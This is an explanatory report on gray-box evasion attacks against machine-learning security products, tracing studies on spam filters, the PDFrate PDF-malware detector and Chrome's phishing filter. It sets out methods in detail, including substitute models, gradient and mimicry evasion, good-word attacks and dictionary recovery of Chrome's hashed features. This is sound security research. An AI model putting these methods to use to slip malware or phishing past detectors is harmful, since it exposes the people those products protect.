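# Gray-box attacks on commercial AI-based security products

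## What the attacker knows and how it is learned

In a gray-box attack on a security product, someone who knows part of how the product works tries to get something harmful past it. The products are antivirus programs, email filters and the phishing warnings in web browsers. For a long time they relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns that analysts take from malicious software (malware) they have already examined. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a signature only catches malware that somebody has already collected and confirmed, and that by the end of 2020 the antivirus company Kaspersky was detecting about 360,000 malicious files a day. Vendors therefore added machine learning models, which they train on a large collection of harmful and harmless files in the hope that the models will also recognise malware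 nobody has seen before.

The detector is the part of the product that classifies items as malicious or benign. Evasion means changing a malicious item so that the detector classifies it as benign but the item still does its harm. How much partial knowledge helps with evasion depends on which parts of the product the attacker has obtained.

### One file on its way to a verdict

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) file format, which Ling and colleagues divide into three groups of information. A header tells Windows how to load the program, sections hold the code and data, and there may be leftover bytes at the end that Windows never loads into memory. An attacker can therefore change much of the file without changing what the program does.

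A model takes numbers as input, so the product first runs a feature extractor, which converts the file into a list of measured properties, or features. In 2021, Kaspersky described a typical set of features for a neural network it had built to resemble the one in its own product. The extractor recorded file sizes, the number of functions the program imports, statistics on the bytes in each section (such as how random they look) and the text strings in the file. A file can contain any number of different strings, but the model needs an input of fixed length, so Kaspersky's extractor stored them in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. A few fixed formulas converted each string into positions in the row, and the extractor set the bits at those positions to 1. Different strings can share a bit, which keeps the row short but loses a little information.

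The model then turns the features into a score. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) writes this as f(z) = φ(x), where z is the file, x is the list of features extracted from it and φ is the model. The score f(z) lies between 0 and 1, and the detector labels the file malicious if f(z) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. With invented numbers, if the downloaded program scores 0.93 and the threshold is 0.90, the detector flags it. An attacker can get the program through by lowering its score to 0.89, even though that score is still high.

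Vendors set the threshold to limit false alarms, because customers would soon uninstall a product that kept deleting legitimate software. Kaspersky chose a threshold at which its network would wrongly flag one benign file in 100,000. At that setting, the network on its own caught only about 60% of the malware in the test collection, even before anyone had tried to fool it.

A commercial product's verdict rarely depends on the model's score alone. Many products also use allowlists (files or publishers to trust regardless of score) and overrides, which are rules that let the vendor correct known mistakes of the model without retraining it. Either can turn a high score into a benign verdict, so they interest an attacker as much as the model does. The product may then consult the vendor's servers, which have newer information and can run larger models. Kaspersky lists the components of its own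 product as features from the file at rest and from its behaviour, statistics gathered in the cloud, hand-written rules, several different models, and human analysts for ambiguous cases. It concludes that confusing one model will not by itself get malware past the whole product. Kaspersky is describing its own software, but the reasoning seems right, and an evasion rate measured against a single model is best read as an upper limit on what the same files would achieve against the full product with every layer enabled.

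### Which parts the customer holds

The feature extractor usually runs on the protected computer. Kaspersky calls this typical of the industry and gives three reasons. The law restricts what a vendor may take from a user's machine, and whole files can contain anything. Sending every file would also use too much bandwidth, whereas the extracted features are small. Finally, the product must reach a verdict while the user is waiting to open the file, so it cannot upload every file first.

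The model can run on the customer's machine or on the vendor's servers. A compact model on the customer's machine answers immediately and works without a network connection. A complex one may need more memory and computing power than a vendor can use on an office laptop, so the vendor keeps it on its own servers, where it receives features from the client program and returns a verdict.

An email filter can keep its whole detector on the mail server, since messages pass through the server anyway. An outsider then sees only whether a message arrived, unless the filter adds other information to it.

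Anyone who buys an endpoint product, meaning antivirus or similar software that runs on the protected computer, has a copy of every part the vendor shipped. An attacker can reverse engineer that copy at leisure on a machine with no connection to the vendor, working out how the software functions without its source code. The vendor can slow the attacker by encrypting the model file or scrambling the code, but the attacker's own computer has to decode both to run them.

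### What there is to know

Evidence that Li and colleagues gathered from the research literature suggests that features matter most, because they determine which changes to a file can have any effect. For example, the published model MalConv reads a program's raw bytes only up to a maximum length, such as 2 megabytes, and cuts off the rest. An attacker who does not know about the limit may put a lot of work into bytes that never reach the model.

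Knowing the features also helps with a difficulty that does not arise with images. A researcher who wants to fool an image classifier can adjust the pixels almost freely, but a modified program must still be a valid file, run, and do its damage. Ling and colleagues treat these three requirements as what sets the field apart. An attacker may calculate a list of features that the model would score as benign and then find no working program that has them. Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, call this the inverse feature mapping problem. An attacker who has the extractor cannot run it backwards, but can run each altered file through it and see the resulting features.

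Outsiders usually know least about the training data. Ling and colleagues note that security companies treat their malware samples as private property and rarely release them. An attacker can still collect samples and label them with VirusTotal, which checks each file with nearly 70 antivirus engines. The engines often disagree, so the labels are imperfect.

The attacker may also know the model's type or weights. The type is the general design, such as a neural network of a certain size or a set of decision trees. The weights are the numbers that training sets within that design. An attacker who has a neural network's weights can compute the gradient, which shows how much a slight change in each feature would change the score. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by trying changes and observing the result.

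How hard it is to evade a detector by querying it depends on what the detector returns. If it returns a score, a fall from 0.93 to 0.91 shows that the last change helped. If it returns only a verdict, known as a hard label, the attacker sees "malicious" both times and learns almost nothing until the file crosses the threshold. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates score-based from decision-based attacks on this basis in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2). It adds that recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries, though that figure is for machine-learning classifiers in general, not antivirus products. Knowing the threshold helps less, but it lets an attacker working offline judge when to stop.

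Li and colleagues turn most of this into five numbers:

- a₁ is the share of the training files that the attacker knows.
- a₂ is 1 if the attacker knows what special defence the vendor has built into the model, and 0 otherwise.
- a₃ is the share of the features that the attacker knows.
- a₄ runs from 0 to 1 and measures knowledge of the learning algorithm, including the weights.
- a₅ is 1 if the attacker can query the detector without limit, and 0 if there is a limit.

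If an extractor computes 2,000 features (an invented figure) and the attacker has identified 1,500 of them, a₃ is 1,500/2,000, or 0.75. Five zeros describe a black-box attack and five ones a white-box attack. Gray-box attacks fall between these but can't be ranked on a single scale. An attacker at (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) knows every feature and nothing else, an attacker at (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has half the training files and nothing else, and neither knows more than the other. A success rate for "a gray-box attack" therefore means little unless it comes with a description of what the attacker knew. The scheme also covers only the model, so it has no entry for other parts of the product, such as allowlists and overrides.

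### White-box, gray-box, black-box

NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings that the developers choose before training). In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. NIST's examples are an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, one who has the model and its parameters but not the training data, and one who knows the feature representation and has data similar to the training set. NIST notes that knowledge of the features is important in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where features are extracted from the data before it reaches the model.

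Kaspersky classifies attacks by where the product's software runs. If the model ships inside the client program, an attacker can extract it, and the attack is white-box. If only the feature extractor ships with the client, and the attacker can scan any file and see the verdict, the attack is gray-box. If feature extraction also runs on the vendor's servers, the attack is black-box, which Kaspersky considers the hardest case for an attacker.

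The two usages classify the best-known case differently. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance's antivirus product, whose model ran on the customer's computer. Kaspersky cites this as a white-box scenario, but under NIST's general definition it is gray-box, because a shipped model does not come with the vendor's training data. NIST is not quite consistent, since its chapter on evasion defines white-box as requiring full knowledge of only the architecture and parameters, not the training data. Capozzi and colleagues take the broad view that any partial knowledge, such as knowing the categories of features, makes an attack gray-box.

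| Runs on the customer's machine | Stays with the vendor | Kaspersky's term | Wider sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor and model | Training data, cloud checks | White-box | Gray-box |
| Extractor only | Model, training data, cloud checks | Gray-box | Gray-box |
| Neither | Everything | Black-box | Black-box, until something leaks |

From here on, "gray-box" is used in the wider sense that the attacker knows some, but not all, of the detector's internals. This fits the commercial cases better because hardly any outsiders have a vendor's training data and cloud systems as well as its model. However, it also covers very different levels of knowledge, from having extracted the model's weights to having read a patent.

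Confidence scores are on the border between black-box and gray-box knowledge. NIST counts them among the answers a black-box attacker may receive. A Kaspersky team also used the term black-box for a contest it entered, in which phishing detectors returned a probability for each submitted page. That seems reasonable where the score is part of the service. Where a product is meant to show outsiders only a verdict, or only a delivered message, a leaked score is inside information, and attacks that use it belong with the gray-box cases.

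### Where the knowledge comes from

*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, covers much of what attackers do to learn about a detector. The name stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. According to teaching notes by Yee Wei Law, it began in 2020 as a threat matrix that MITRE and Microsoft released with companies such as IBM and Nvidia, and took its present name in 2021. It includes case studies and a list of techniques, each graded as feasible, demonstrated or realized.

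Several of those case studies concern security products, including the Cylance bypass and an evasion of Proofpoint's email protection. NIST notes that both were demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to attacks in the wild. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has parallel records, including *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* (2023) and *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks* (2023), which covers Kaspersky's experiment on its own model.

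An attacker can learn the most from the shipped software. Its program files contain the extractor and sometimes the model, allowlists and overrides. Model files often use one of a few standard formats, and MITRE notes that an attacker can search for these in public places such as software repositories and cloud storage. If such a file is part of the deployed model, the attacker can develop evasions directly against it. MITRE grades the gathering of public AI material as "realized", its highest grade.

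Products also reveal information about their decisions while they run. An endpoint product may keep a log for the customer's administrators that records a score or the name of the rule that fired. An email filter may write its results into the message headers, the technical lines that travel with a message and that most mail programs hide. Staff use these entries to find out why a message went missing, and an attacker can use them for the same purpose. Leaked scores of this kind exposed Proofpoint's filter in 2019.

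Vendors deliberately publish a good deal about how their products work. A patent has to describe an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, and speakers at conferences have to explain something of their method to impress the audience. MITRE lists journal papers, preprints and technical blogs as possible sources for attackers, and notes that blogs tend to contain more practical detail, such as the frameworks a company uses. However, it rates the use of blogs as only "feasible", while it rates the use of preprints as "demonstrated". Publications also go out of date, so an attacker still has to check whether the information applies to the current product.

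Attackers can work faster when a product uses open-source components. According to MITRE, organisations often train a publicly available model design on private data, and an attacker who recognises the design can build a more faithful imitation. Recognising the design reveals the model type, but the weights remain private unless the vendor adopted a public model unchanged.

The last source is the detector's verdicts. An attacker can submit many items, record the verdicts and infer how the detector produces them. The vendor of a cloud service can count the queries, slow them down or close the account. An installed product that reaches its verdicts locally has no such protection, because the attacker can scan as many files as they like on a disconnected machine.

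### Substitute models and transfer

An attacker who lacks the real model can train a substitute model, also called a surrogate, proxy or copycat. The attacker collects files and obtains a label for each, ideally from the target detector. If the feature extractor is available, the attacker uses it to turn the files into the same features the real model receives. They then train their own model on this data. Because they have its weights, they can compute gradients and work out evasions against it, offline and unobserved. Finally, they try the altered files on the real detector. MITRE also describes training a substitute on data that resembles the vendor's or using a ready-made public model, and warns that such preparation is hard to prevent when it happens offline.

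An evasion transfers when a malicious file altered to pass the substitute also passes the real detector. For example, if 1,000 altered files pass the substitute and 600 of them also pass the real detector, the evasion has transferred in 60% of cases.

An attack can transfer from the substitute to the target even though the two models have different weights and perhaps different designs. The explanation NIST reports from several studies is that models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping boundaries between classes, so a file that has crossed one model's boundary has a fair chance of having crossed the other's. NIST also cites work that found two main influences on transfer, the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

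For malware, Li and colleagues conclude that knowing the defender's feature set is critical to the success of transfer attacks. This is plausible because a substitute model built on the wrong features may lead the attacker to alter properties that the real detector does not measure. According to AVID's record of the Kaspersky experiment, which makes a stronger claim, feature knowledge is "enough" for an attack. This holds for the single model that Kaspersky attacked, where the attacker could also scan files to obtain labels, but it does not establish whether the same is true of the product's other layers.

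Capozzi and colleagues give a reason not to overrate inside knowledge. They attacked models that judge whether two pieces of machine code come from the same source code, by inserting one instruction at a time. Ordinary PC processors have 3,684 instruction variants, far too many to try at each step. An attacker who knows the model's features can search only the instructions that affect them and get the same result with much less computing. But the researchers also built a black-box method that learned from the model's answers which instructions were promising, and it matched or beat the gray-box version. However, their black-box attacker could send unlimited queries, which a vendor with a cloud service need not allow. Knowing the features should help an attacker more as the number of allowed queries falls.

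Li and colleagues conclude that defenders should keep the feature set secret, for instance by randomising it. This advice is hard to follow for an endpoint product, because privacy law, bandwidth and speed push the vendor to run the feature extractor on the customer's machine, and the attacker can be a customer.

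## First measurements of what partial knowledge is worth, 2005–2014

Some of the earliest measurements of how partial knowledge helps an attacker date from 2005 and concern spam filters. By 2014 researchers were asking the same question about a working detector of malicious PDF files. None of the targets was a commercial product, so the researchers could give a simulated attacker one more piece of information at a time and see what changed, which is rarely possible with a vendor's software.

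### A worked example

Suppose a file scores 5 and the detector flags anything above 0. The attacker has one attempt and may add two of ten available properties to the file. Two of the ten lower the score by 3 each, and the other eight do nothing. The attacker succeeds only by adding both useful properties, which lowers the score to 5 − 3 − 3 = −1. Adding only one of them leaves the score at 2.

There are 45 ways to choose two properties out of ten, so an attacker who chooses blindly has a 1 in 45 chance of success, or about 2%. If the attacker has narrowed the ten to four candidates that include the right two, only six pairs remain and the chance rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%, even without knowing the weight of any property. An attacker who knows the weights picks the right pair every time.

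The example is simplified. With unlimited attempts, the blind attacker would get through by the 45th try at the latest, so knowledge would save effort but not change whether the attack succeeded. If the detector returned scores, the attacker could find both useful properties within ten tests by adding one property at a time. In a real detector, some additions raise the score, changing one property can change others, and the file has to keep working. Partial knowledge may also be wrong, in which case the four candidates might not include the right two.

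### How many queries a cheap evasion takes

Earlier theoretical work had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and asked how many queries an attacker would need to find a cheap evasion. Their attacker knows the features and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The filter returns only hard labels. Each change to the message has a cost, because a spam email without its sales pitch is not worth sending. They write the cost of a message x as

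a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. The attacker wants the cheapest message that passes. Lowd and Meek count the attack as feasible if the number of queries grows only as a fixed power of the number of features and of the size of the problem's description, and does not, for instance, double with every feature added.

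Some detectors resist this. If a detector passed only two possible items and the attacker held the one that suited them less, they could find the other only by luck or by trying every possible item. Linear detectors, which included many spam filters of the time, are much easier to attack. A linear detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the item if the sum exceeds a threshold, as in the worked example.

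When the features can take any numerical value, the attacker starts from the blocked message and changes its features one by one to match the message that passed, until the verdict flips. The feature that flipped it must have a nonzero weight, and the resulting message is very close to the threshold. The attacker then moves each remaining feature until the verdict flips again, and uses the distance to calculate that feature's weight relative to the first one. The minimum-cost evasion changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure gets as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes with a feasible number of queries.

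Features that are either present or absent, such as words, are harder because the attacker cannot change them gradually. Even determining whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, the attacker does not need to know this about every word. They can start with the message that passes, undo its differences from the ideal spam one at a time, and then try to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one. They stop when no such step gets past the filter. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice as many as necessary. If an evasion with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would outweigh the two weakest in the current message combined, and a swap would still be possible.

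To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, which calculates each word's weight separately from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. The filters used almost 290,000 features, and the attacker knew 23,000 of them, all English words. The median attack changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and changed 10 words and took 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that flipped the verdict, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

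Shortening the word list gave the most useful result on the value of partial knowledge. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median fell to 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy, and the messages needed 34 and 12 changes, respectively. A list of 1,000 random words did about as well, so the saving seems to have come from having fewer words to test rather than better ones. In the worked example, the short list had to contain the two right properties, but in a spam filter many words each lower the score a little. However, both short lists contained only words that the filter used as features, which a real attacker would have to know or guess.

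### Good words

The same year, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* compared attackers who could send test messages to the filter with attackers who could not. In a good-word attack, the spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds words typical of legitimate email. Lowd and Meek again used filters trained on the Hotmail data, and measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. In 2019, researchers used the related idea of appending benign strings against Cylance's antivirus product.

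Attackers without test messages had to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made detection more likely, because spammers were already padding their messages with random words and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam. Common English words helped, but attackers needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), in the security publication *Virus Bulletin*, reported that random or common words had proved ineffective against a naive Bayes filter, which is a fair summary of the results for those two lists. Attackers needed only 112 words against naive Bayes when they chose words that were frequent in ordinary English text but rare in a public archive of spam. This method works because it is close to how naive Bayes computes its weights, so the attacker was in effect building a substitute model from public text.

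Testing words against the filter shortened the list further. The quicker method stopped at the first good words it found, while the slower one ranked the candidates to find the best.

| Method | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
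| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures for guessing somewhat overstate how well it works, because they come from the best of four collections of English text for each filter. An attacker who cannot query the filter cannot tell which collection is best. News articles worked best against naive Bayes, but an attacker using them against maximum entropy would have needed 735 words.

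When nobody was attacking it, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to defeat by sending test messages. It gave some words very large weights, so an attacker needed to find only a few of them. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

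Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. With up to 100 words added per message, the tested word lists made the naive Bayes filter block 63% to 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99% less. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on the altered spam, both blocked about as much as they had before the attack. A list of good words therefore soon loses its value, provided the vendor sees the altered messages and retrains faster than spammers can compile new lists. Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary.

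### Perfect and limited knowledge

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time*, extended the analysis beyond linear detectors. They write the detector's score as g(x), and the detector flags an item if g(x) is 0 or more. The attacker starts from a malicious item x⁰ and looks for the altered item x* that solves

x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

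Here ĝ is the attacker's estimate of the score, d measures how far the altered item is from the original, and d_max is the most alteration the attacker will accept. For a spam message, d could be the number of changed words. The attacker minimises the score rather than stopping once it drops below 0, because the defender could move the threshold slightly and catch an item that only just passes.

An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained model, so ĝ is g. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of model but has neither its weights nor its training data. They train a substitute model on similar items and use its score as ĝ. In both cases, the attacker takes small gradient descent steps and stays within d_max.

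This search can go wrong. It may lead to an item unlike anything in the training data, where the model has no evidence to go on and the substitute may disagree with the real detector. It may also get stuck on a plateau where small changes make no difference. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to known benign items, and minimised

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

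The sum runs over n benign items xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, and h sets what counts as close. The parameter λ sets how much resemblance matters compared with the score, and when λ = 0 only the score matters.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, and trained on half of them in each run. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files. With perfect knowledge and λ = 0, adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine (SVM), a model that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from both.

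The attacker with limited knowledge trained the substitute on only 100 files and did nearly as well. Biggio and colleagues describe the chance of evasion without the resemblance term as "only slightly lower" than with perfect knowledge, and give the results as graphs. Querying the detector for labels added little. The detector classified almost all of the files correctly, so the true labels worked about as well.

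Even with perfect knowledge, including the weights, the attacker at first had little success against the neural networks, because their gradient was close to zero for many malicious files and gave the search no direction. Adding the resemblance term provided a direction and made evasion much more frequent at both levels of knowledge. Against the linear SVM, the same term made the attack less efficient.

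The small gap between perfect and limited knowledge depends on assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker knew every feature and the type of model, and drew the 100 files from the same collection as the detector's training data, so knowing the real weights would have added little. A vendor's private malware collection may differ a lot from anything an outsider can gather.

### PDFrate, a detector in use

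In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov applied the method to a detector they did not control. PDFrate was a free online service, built by academics, that scored any PDF file a visitor uploaded. It calculated 202 features, such as the number of fonts or the length of the author's name, and passed them to a random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees that each voted on the file. The score was the share of trees that voted "malicious".

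Šrndić and Laskov divided what an attacker might know into the features (F), the training data (T) and the classifier (C), meaning the model's type and settings. They obtained each from public sources:

- **Features:** PDFrate's designers had described 135 of the 202 features in a technical report. Šrndić and Laskov rewrote the code for extracting them and checked it against the information the online service displayed for test files. They could change 68 features without damaging a file, 33 of them only upwards.
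- **Training data:** PDFrate ran three models, and one of them had been trained on 10,000 files from a public collection. The designers had published a list identifying the files, and Šrndić and Laskov found all but one. They attacked only this model.
- **Classifier:** The original paper named the algorithm, and the software was public.

An attacker without PDFrate's training data used a replacement set of the same size, made up of malicious files from VirusTotal and presumably harmless ones from web searches. An attacker without knowledge of the classifier substituted an SVM for it.

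Šrndić and Laskov tried two attacks. In the first, mimicry, the attacker copies the feature values of a benign file into the malicious one as far as possible. They did this with 30 benign files for each malicious file and submitted the version that scored best on the attacker's own model. The second attack was the gradient search of Biggio and colleagues, including the resemblance term. This search requires a model whose score changes smoothly. A random forest's score does not, so they could use the search only with the SVM.

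Before the attack, 97 of the 100 malicious test files scored 100%. The median scores after it were as follows.

| What the attacker knew | Substitute model | Median after mimicry | Median after gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (F) | SVM, replacement data | 42% | 34% |
| Features and classifier (FC) | Random forest, replacement data | 37% | Not possible |
| Features and training data (FT) | SVM, PDFrate's data | Shown only in a graph | 29% |
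| All three (FTC) | Random forest, PDFrate's data | 28% | Not possible |

The 42%, 34% and 29% follow from ranges and differences that Šrndić and Laskov report, though elsewhere they round the 34% to "about 33%". PDFrate's designers had not published a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every case except when the attacker used mimicry and knew only the features. An external analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

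The attacker did all of this preparation offline and sent only the finished files to PDFrate. These attacks did not need PDFrate's scores, although the attacker could have learned a lot more from them. A detector's scores can be used to rebuild its model, as later happened with Proofpoint's leaked email scores.

### Which piece of knowledge mattered most

Šrndić and Laskov rank knowledge of the features first and knowledge of the training data second. Šrndić kept that view in his 2017 dissertation, *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, calling the training data and type of algorithm "helpful but not crucial".

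The table supports the lower part of this ranking. For mimicry, knowing the classifier lowered the median score by 5 percentage points, and also knowing the training data lowered it by another 9. For the gradient search, knowing the training data lowered the score by 5 points. These gains are modest compared with the fall from 100% that the attacker achieved without either kind of knowledge. Switching from mimicry to the gradient search, with no extra knowledge, lowered the score by 8 points.

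Having the real training data also helped an attacker tell in advance which files would pass, which matters when the attacker gets only one attempt. With the right classifier but replacement training data, the attacker's copy of the detector predicted a median score of 18%, while PDFrate returned 37%. With the real training data, the copy predicted 29% and PDFrate returned 28%.

The case for putting features first is less direct. Every attacker in the study knew them, because Šrndić and Laskov were not aware of any technique for an attacker who did not. The study therefore did not measure how the same attack would have gone without that knowledge. It did show that attackers could bring the median down to between 34% and 42%, even though a third of the features were undisclosed and the attackers could change only another third.

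"Features only" also understates what that attacker had, which included 10,000 files collected from elsewhere. These files were not a close match for PDFrate's, and an SVM trained on them classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. Evasions developed against that SVM still cut PDFrate's score by about two thirds. By contrast, Lowd and Meek's spammer with a dictionary knew that the filter used words as features but had no data on which words were good, and the added words backfired. Together, the two studies suggest that knowing the features is most useful to an attacker who also has a reasonable collection of examples, which almost anyone could assemble for PDF files.

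### Numbers and files

PDFrate's designers had tested their detector by giving the most important features of malicious samples random values typical of benign files, and its accuracy dropped severely. But they had changed only the feature values, not the files themselves. Šrndić and Laskov repeated the test with the ten most important features using real files, and the attack was ineffective. They could set only five of the features, and changing one also changed others. For example, adding content makes a file larger, which shifts the relative position of everything in it.

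The designers had also proposed defending the detector by adding samples altered by the expected attack to its training data. Šrndić and Laskov tested this on their own copy of the detector, and it worked well when the real attack matched the expected one. A model trained against the designers' random-value attack detected fewer than 10% of the files in Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry attack. Training it on mimicry samples restored the protection, but a defender would have to know in advance which attack was coming. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters had the same advantage, since the test messages used the same kind of word list as the retraining data.

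## Google's phishing filter inside Chrome, 2016–2023

Unlike PDFrate's designers, Google had published very little about the phishing filter in its Chrome browser. A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or other service so that visitors will type in their passwords. The filter was meant to recognise such pages and warn the user. Chrome had over a billion users by 2015, and each had a copy of the filter.

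Researchers published three attacks on Chrome's phishing filter between 2016 and 2023. They started each attack by reverse engineering the browser, and the second paper also measured how well its attack worked when the attacker knew less.

### Why Chrome judged pages on the user's computer

Chrome first compared each page's address with blacklists from Google and blocked any page that matched. A blacklist can only contain pages that Google has already found, and the average malicious site lasts less than ten minutes, according to *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* by Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), who work on Chrome's security at Google. They add that a site can show Google's crawlers a different page from the one it shows real users.

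Google can scan Gmail attachments on its own servers, but a web page goes straight from the website to the browser, so only the browser is sure to have the page the user will see. Chrome therefore ran the filter itself on every page not on a blacklist.

*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) described the filter as a local version of the model that Google used to maintain its phishing blacklist. Google trained that model on about ten million addresses from the previous three months and accepted no more than 150 a week from any one domain, which made it hard for an attacker to influence the training.

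Google builds Chrome from an open-source project called Chromium. According to a comment in Chromium's source file `client_model.proto`, Google trains the phishing filter's model on its servers and the browser then downloads it. Anyone who installed Chrome therefore received the finished model, but not the training data, which Google kept.

### How the filter scored a page

Liang and colleagues worked out the scoring method by reading Chromium's code and watching it run. The filter used three groups of features:

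- **Address:** for example, whether the page's address contained a number instead of a name.
- **Structure:** for example, whether the page had a password field, or what share of its links led to other sites.
- **Text:** whether particular words, or phrases of up to five words, appeared on the page.

A yes-or-no feature had the value 1 or 0, and a share had a value between 0 and 1. The filter combined these features in 2,130 rules. Every rule had a weight, and all but the first had between one and four features. For each rule, the filter multiplied the weight by the values of the features, and then it added up the results:

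x = w₁ + Σ wᵢ · (vᵢ₁ × vᵢ₂ × …)

The first weight, w₁, applied to every page, and the sum runs over the other 2,129 rules. The filter then converted x into a score between 0 and 1:

score = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

The filter treated the page as phishing if the score was at least 0.5, which happens when x is at least 0. This is a logistic regression model. Once the features are combined into rules, it is a linear detector like the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked in 2005.

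Liang and colleagues give two example rules, one with a single feature and a weight of about 2.52, and the other with two features and a weight of about −1.27. Suppose w₁ is −2 (an invented figure) and a page triggers only the first rule. Then x is 0.52, the score is 0.63 and the filter flags the page. If the attacker adds both features of the second rule, x falls to −0.75 and the score to 0.32, so the page passes. Adding only one of them would not change the score, because the missing feature has the value 0, which keeps the rule's product at 0.

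An attacker who knows just one feature of a rule that raises the score can switch the rule off by removing that feature. To trigger a rule that lowers the score, the attacker needs to know every feature in it.

### Recovering the rules

As a precaution against people who looked inside the browser, Google stored the features in the filter's rules only as SHA-256 hashes. SHA-256 turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length, and nobody knows a way to calculate the text from the number. When a user opened a page, Chrome wrote each of the page's features as a short text, hashed it and checked whether the result matched a hash in the rules. This let the filter recognise a suspicious word without containing the word itself.

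To find the model, Liang and colleagues opened a phishing page and a legitimate page in Chromium and compared which parts of the program ran for each. This led them to the function that calculates the score, and they traced its inputs back. They read the weights out of the browser's memory, along with the hashes of 1,009 features.

Liang and colleagues could identify 14 of the features immediately, because the source code contained their names. For the other 995, the code showed only how the browser turned a feature into text before hashing it. They therefore collected likely candidates, formatted them the same way, hashed them and looked for matches. For features based on web addresses, they used lists of domain names and millions of known phishing and legitimate addresses. For features based on words, they used large collections of text in seven languages and then tried combinations of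 letters.

An ordinary desktop computer recovered 426 of the 563 address features in about half an hour. Recovering 375 of the 432 word features took about 25 hours. With the 14 features from the source code, Liang and colleagues had 815 of the 1,009 features, or 81%.

| Rules | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature recovered | 1,807 | 84.8% |
| Some features recovered | 196 | 9.2% |
| No feature recovered | 127 | 6.0% |

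They did slightly worse on the most important rules. Of the 100 rules that raised the score most, they recovered 66 completely and 20 in part. Of the 100 that lowered it most, they recovered 77 completely and 21 in part.

This report treats the attack as gray-box because Liang and colleagues lacked Google's training data and about a fifth of the features, though they call the setting white-box.

### Why hashing did not hide the features

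Liang and colleagues call their method a collision attack, but it is more commonly called a dictionary attack. The attacker guesses an input, hashes it and checks whether the result is on the list, so there is no need to reverse the hash function. Hashing protects a secret only if there are too many possible inputs to try.

A word on a web page is not safe in this respect, unlike a random 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. There are about 217 billion strings of up to eight letters of the English alphabet, and a computer that tests ten million per second (a modest speed chosen for illustration) would try them all in six hours. Most of these strings are not words in any language, so an attacker with a good dictionary needs far less time.

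Chrome's design also helped the attacker because the browser had to hash the features of every page the user visited, so everything needed to calculate a hash was on the user's machine. Mixing a secret value into each text before hashing would not have protected the filter, because the browser would have needed that value too. A slower hash function would have delayed every user as well as the attacker. The attacker could also compare each guess with all 995 hashes at once, and a guess that matched was almost certainly right.

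A list of candidate words in the browser made phrases easier to guess. The browser ignored any word not on the list, and the list was hashed with a faster function than the phrases. An attacker could therefore test single words first and build phrases only from those that matched. For example, a hypothetical dictionary of 100,000 words produces 10 billion two-word phrases, but if only 2,000 of the words match, 4 million phrases remain.

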